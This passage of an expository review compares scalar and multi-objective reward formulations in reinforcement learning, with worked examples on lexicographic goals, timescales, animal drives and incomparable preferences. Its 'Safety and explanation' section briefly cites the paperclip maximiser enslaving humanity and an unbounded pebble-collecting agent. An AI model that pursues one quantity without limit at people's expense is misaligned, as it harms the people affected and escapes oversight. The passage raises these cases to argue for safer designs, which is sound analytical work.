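The theorem does not cover rewards that change during training. In fact, Skalse and Abate suggest a method for such goals that amounts to an adaptive reward. If the ranking comes from a differentiable function U(J₁, …, J_k), they propose adjusting the policy's parameters θ along the gradient of U. By the chain rule,

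$$\nabla_\theta U = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\partial U}{\partial J_i}\,\nabla_\theta J_i.$$

An ordinary policy-gradient learner would follow this direction if its reward were the sum of the rewards weighted by ∂U/∂J_i. The weights depend on the current returns, so they change as the policy improves. The theorem rules out a scalar reward that ranks all policies, and this method doesn't provide one.

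Miura shows that a vector of rewards, each with its own threshold, can separate a set of acceptable policies from a set of unacceptable ones if and only if no unacceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as a mixture of acceptable ones. The number of rewards needed is never more than the number of unacceptable policies. If all the policies are deterministic, the condition holds unless an acceptable and an unacceptable policy have the same occupancy measure. This is because the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy is a corner of the polytope of possible occupancy measures, and a corner is never a mixture of other points.

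In the environment that switches between two states, the agent should use action 2 in exactly one of them. Miura gives each use of action 2 a reward of 1 on one objective and −1 on the other, with thresholds of 2 and −8. A policy meets both thresholds if its discounted number of uses is between 2 and 8. With a discount factor of 0.9, the acceptable policies have about 4.7 and 5.3 discounted uses, and the unacceptable ones have 0 and 10.

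A cost player could enforce these thresholds by adjusting a weight on each objective. But a coin toss between the two unacceptable policies would average 5 and also meet them, because the thresholds apply to expected returns.

### Strict priorities

A lexicographic goal ranks policies by one objective and uses the next only to break ties. Vamplew and colleagues point out that no scalar can represent such a ranking.

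Suppose any gain in safety outweighs any gain in speed, and both can take any value from 0 to 1. No scalar can represent this ordering. The standard argument is that, at each level of safety, a scalar would have to give full speed a higher number than zero speed, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. Gaps for different levels of safety can't overlap, so each would have to contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more levels of safety than fractions.

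Choosing the best policy is much easier than ranking them all. Suppose three deterministic policies have these scores for safety and speed: P has (10, 0), Q has (9, 100) and S has (10, 5). S is best under a lexicographic goal that puts safety first. It is also best under a fixed reward equal to safety plus ε times speed, for any positive ε below 1/95. In any finite MDP, a small enough positive weight on the lower-priority objective gives the lexicographic optimum, because there are only finitely many deterministic policies to compare.

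The same reward still gets the full ranking wrong. Let ε be 0.01, and consider a policy that follows S but switches to Q once in a thousand runs. It is slightly less safe than P, so the lexicographic goal ranks it below P, but the weighted sum ranks it above P, at 10.05 to 10, because it is faster. A smaller ε produces the same error for a policy that switches more rarely. Skalse and Abate prove that no fixed reward reproduces a lexicographic ranking if at least two of the objectives vary across policies and are neither equivalent nor exact opposites.

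The criticism holds for rankings even when the reward adapts, because the cost player needs a function f to start from and no scalar function represents the goal. A designer could first find the highest achievable safety, then require it as a constraint while the learner maximises speed. This avoids guessing ε, but it reaches the same policy as a well-chosen fixed reward. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops an axiomatic theory of MDPs with lexicographic goals instead of reducing them to a scalar.

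### When priorities change

Vamplew and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that has learned from one reward combining travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use. If the price of fuel rises sharply, someone has to redefine the reward and the car has to learn again. A multi-objective agent can learn good policies for many weightings of these objectives in advance, which they call multi-policy learning, and switch to a suitable one as soon as the price changes.

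An adaptive reward changes the weights automatically, but the learner still has to train on each new reward. The alternating learner in the three-policy example can return to A or B quickly only if it has kept both policies.

If the designer has kept the policies and their separate scores, a change of priorities may need no training. Suppose each point on objective 2 now counts double, so the user values the smaller of the first score and twice the second. Following A two thirds of the time gives average scores of 6.7 and 3.3, which are worth 6.7 under the new criterion, compared with 5 for the old mixture. This works because, much as in multi-policy learning, the designer has several policies and knows how each performs on each objective. It would fail if the new priorities required a policy that the cost player had never led the learner to find.

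According to the forum post, a scalar agent could keep its model of how the environment behaves but would still need many observations of the new reward. A learner doesn't need those observations in the version of the convex MDP algorithm that gives it the complete table of rewards each round, because it could work out a new policy from its model without further experience. However, that learner receives much more than a single number per step.

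### Objectives on different timescales

An animal in pain has to respond at once, but a hungry one can wait for hours or days. Vamplew and colleagues conclude that one reward signal could not combine pain and hunger. *Rational Multi-Objective Agents Must Admit Non-Markov Reward Representations* (Pitis, Bailey and Ba, 2022) proves a related result, which *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) develops further. If the objectives can have different discount factors, no Markov reward can combine them and satisfy the four standard axioms of rational choice plus two more. The first added axiom, Pareto indifference, is that options equally good for every objective are equally good overall. The second, dynamic consistency, is that an agent doesn't abandon a plan just because the time to carry it out has come.

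Procrastination is a familiar example of the problem. Suppose a student's discount factor is 0.5 per day for rest and 0.9 for the benefits of work. Tomorrow the student can rest, for a value of 1.5, or work, for a value of 1. Today, those options are worth 0.75 and 0.9, so the student plans to work. If the student reevaluates them tomorrow, rest will have the higher value and the student will choose it, and this can happen every day.

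To keep to the plan, the student has to keep discounting from today's starting point, so that rest loses weight relative to work as time passes. The combined reward then depends on the history, or at least on elapsed time. If the discount factors were equal, the relative weights would stay the same and an ordinary Markov reward would be enough.

A changing scalar can therefore meet this objection, but its weights follow a timetable rather than responding, as the cost player does, to which objective lags. The result also doesn't show that the learner needs a vector, since Pitis and his co-authors resolve the problem with a history-dependent way of combining the objectives.

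Mertens and colleagues argue that some problems involve several timescales. In their example, a company assigns three employees to three tasks that expose them to toxic substances. A high dose can do harm in a day, moderate doses over a month, and low doses over years. They match these timescales to three criteria, which apply a utility function to each step, to the total for each run, and to the average over many runs.

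The most skilled employee does the most toxic task and receives a dose of about 17.5 a day, while the other two receive about 10 and 8. All three doses are below the daily danger level of 25. Over 30 days, however, the first employee receives about 525, which is above the monthly danger level of 400. Rotating the tasks lowers the first employee's monthly dose, but it raises the other two employees' doses and on some days puts one of them above the daily level.

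In the experiments, the agent trained on single steps mostly left employees on the tasks that suited their skills. The agent trained on monthly totals rotated them and kept everyone near 400. The agent trained on long-run averages protected two employees at the expense of the least experienced one, and an agent trained on all three criteria did this even more. The researchers used a different algorithm for each criterion and only three random seeds, so some of the differences may come from the algorithms.

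The convex MDP theorem would not solve the long-run version. Harm in this example follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off, so the utility function isn't concave. On the flat upper part of the curve, a further dose to someone already badly exposed adds little harm, so sacrificing one employee can look optimal. Even with a concave utility, a cost player that tracks long-run averages would not account for the daily and monthly limits unless the designer added them separately.

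### Animals with many drives

Vamplew and colleagues accept that natural selection favours a single outcome, reproductive success. But they argue that the animals it produces pursue many separate objectives, such as food, water, social contact and the avoidance of pain, and that no chemical or region in the brain combines them into one fixed reward. They explain that dopamine, the usual candidate, mainly signals the difference between expected and actual reward, so a fully expected reward triggers no dopamine release.

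The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, may represent the value of different options in a common currency. But food has a higher value there when an animal is hungry, and drink when it is thirsty. Vamplew and colleagues describe this as a shifting "exchange rate" between the currency and the animal's drives, and count it against any account based on a single objective.

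The shift looks very much like what a cost player does. Suppose a goal penalises the squared shortfall in food and in water. An animal that lacks 8 units of water and 2 of food gets four times as much reward for a unit of water as for a unit of food. As it drinks, the ratio falls, and the two rewards become equal when the shortfalls do. The animal receives one number at a time, but the exchange rate between food and water depends on what it has already eaten and drunk.

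The evidence therefore counts against fixed weights but does not rule out a scalar reward. If the state includes hunger and thirst, even a fixed reward can produce the shift. But the body has to measure each need separately, as a cost player does. For salt alone, Vamplew and colleagues list taste receptors, signals from digestion and detectors in the blood. A brain that combines these measurements into an adaptive scalar and a brain that learns from a vector could produce the same behavior. Vamplew and colleagues review other people's research and report no experiment that would distinguish the two.

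Selection can favour goals that a fixed reward for individuals does not capture. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models copies of an agent that all face the same situation in each generation. In 80 percent of generations, only copies that complete a task reproduce, and in the other 20 percent, only copies that follow a rule of conduct do. A copy that always does the task has the best individual odds of reproducing, 80 percent. But if every copy does this, they all die out in the first generation that requires following the rule.

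The population grows fastest if 80 percent of copies do the task and 20 percent follow the rule, although each copy then succeeds only 68 percent of the time. If x is the share that does the task, the long-run growth rate is, up to a constant,

$$0.8\log x + 0.2\log(1-x).$$

Maximising this is a convex goal with a randomised solution, like the teacher's 70/30 mix of new problems and revision. The result depends on all copies sharing the same luck.

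None of this refutes the reward-is-enough hypothesis as an explanation of intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent with one external reward might develop several internal ones, as animals did under natural selection. They argue, however, that such an agent would have to modify its own structure, so designing it with several objectives from the start is more practical. This argument is about engineering and leaves open whether a scalar reward could be enough.

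### Safety and explanation

The agent that learns to collect round pebbles might build tools and found companies to get more of them. Vamplew and colleagues compare it to the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence that enslaves humanity to make more paperclips. They worry about any powerful agent that maximises one quantity without limit.

If the goal has a target, an adaptive reward removes the pressure to keep getting more of something. For example, once the teacher's program has set more than 70 percent new problems, further new problems earn less reward than revision. But the designer determines the target by choosing the goal. If the goal is simply to have as many pebbles as possible, f is linear, and the cost player keeps sending the same reward for pebbles forever.

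Brennan and colleagues identify a danger with fixed weights that an adaptive reward partly avoids. If an agent adds the value of a task to a fixed penalty for breaking a rule, a valuable enough task always outweighs the penalty. With a budget on violations, the cost player keeps raising the penalty while the agent exceeds the budget. But the penalty rises only after violations, which is too late if a single violation could be catastrophic. For such cases, they favour prohibiting the action altogether, while noting that a mistaken prohibition can also do harm.

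Vamplew and colleagues also want agents to recognise trade-offs they have never faced. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose controller has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. A multi-objective controller with a measure of its own uncertainty could detect that people's preferred trade-off is uncertain, and call someone or shut down safely. A learner that receives only the combined reward has no separate estimate of the danger to the animal, however often the weights change.

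The same gap makes its actions harder to explain. The forum post describes an agent that could report that going left takes a few seconds longer than going right but halves the risk of hitting someone. A scalar learner can only report that going left has the higher expected reward. The cost player's records help explain why training favoured one policy over another, but they don't show what each action contributes to each objective. In the three-policy example, a user who asked why objective 2 scored nothing would learn only that the designer had drawn A at random.

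A related problem arises in robotics with ordinary sums of rewards. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) describes how adding reward terms can hide that they pull the policy in different directions. Its method splits the sum back into its terms and trains a network with a separate value estimate for each, so that the learner can detect and reduce these conflicts. A cost player could also use such a learner, but the learner would then see more than a scalar.

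### Options that people can't rank

An adaptive reward starts from a function f that scores every possible outcome, but sometimes nobody can supply one. A user who knows only that both objectives matter can't rank A, B and C, because in any pair, each option is better on one objective. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to exclude goals with incomparable options, and recommends being open to other ways of describing goals.

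In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) ask people to compare two examples of behaviour. A person can prefer either one, call them equally good, or call them incomparable. Researchers who train scalar reward models usually discard comparisons that people can't decide. Drago and colleagues treat these as evidence of a conflict between objectives, and infer a reward with several dimensions. The designer has to specify the number of objectives in advance.

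Letting people answer "incomparable" makes learning harder. People should give that answer when one option is much faster and much less safe than the other, in either order. Halfway between these two cases the options are equal, so "equally good" should be the most likely answer. A model that fits this pattern has a lower loss for predicting "incomparable" at the two extremes than in the middle, so the loss isn't convex. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with the right behaviour has a convex loss for every answer. Their bound on the learned model's error therefore includes a term that more data doesn't remove.

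Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend the critics' case to AI systems that serve people with conflicting values. If those people agree on a concave utility for average outcomes, a cost player can use it to train an ordinary learner. If they don't, the cost player has no basis for choosing weights, but a multi-objective learner can still find a range of policies that no other policy beats on every objective, for them to choose from.
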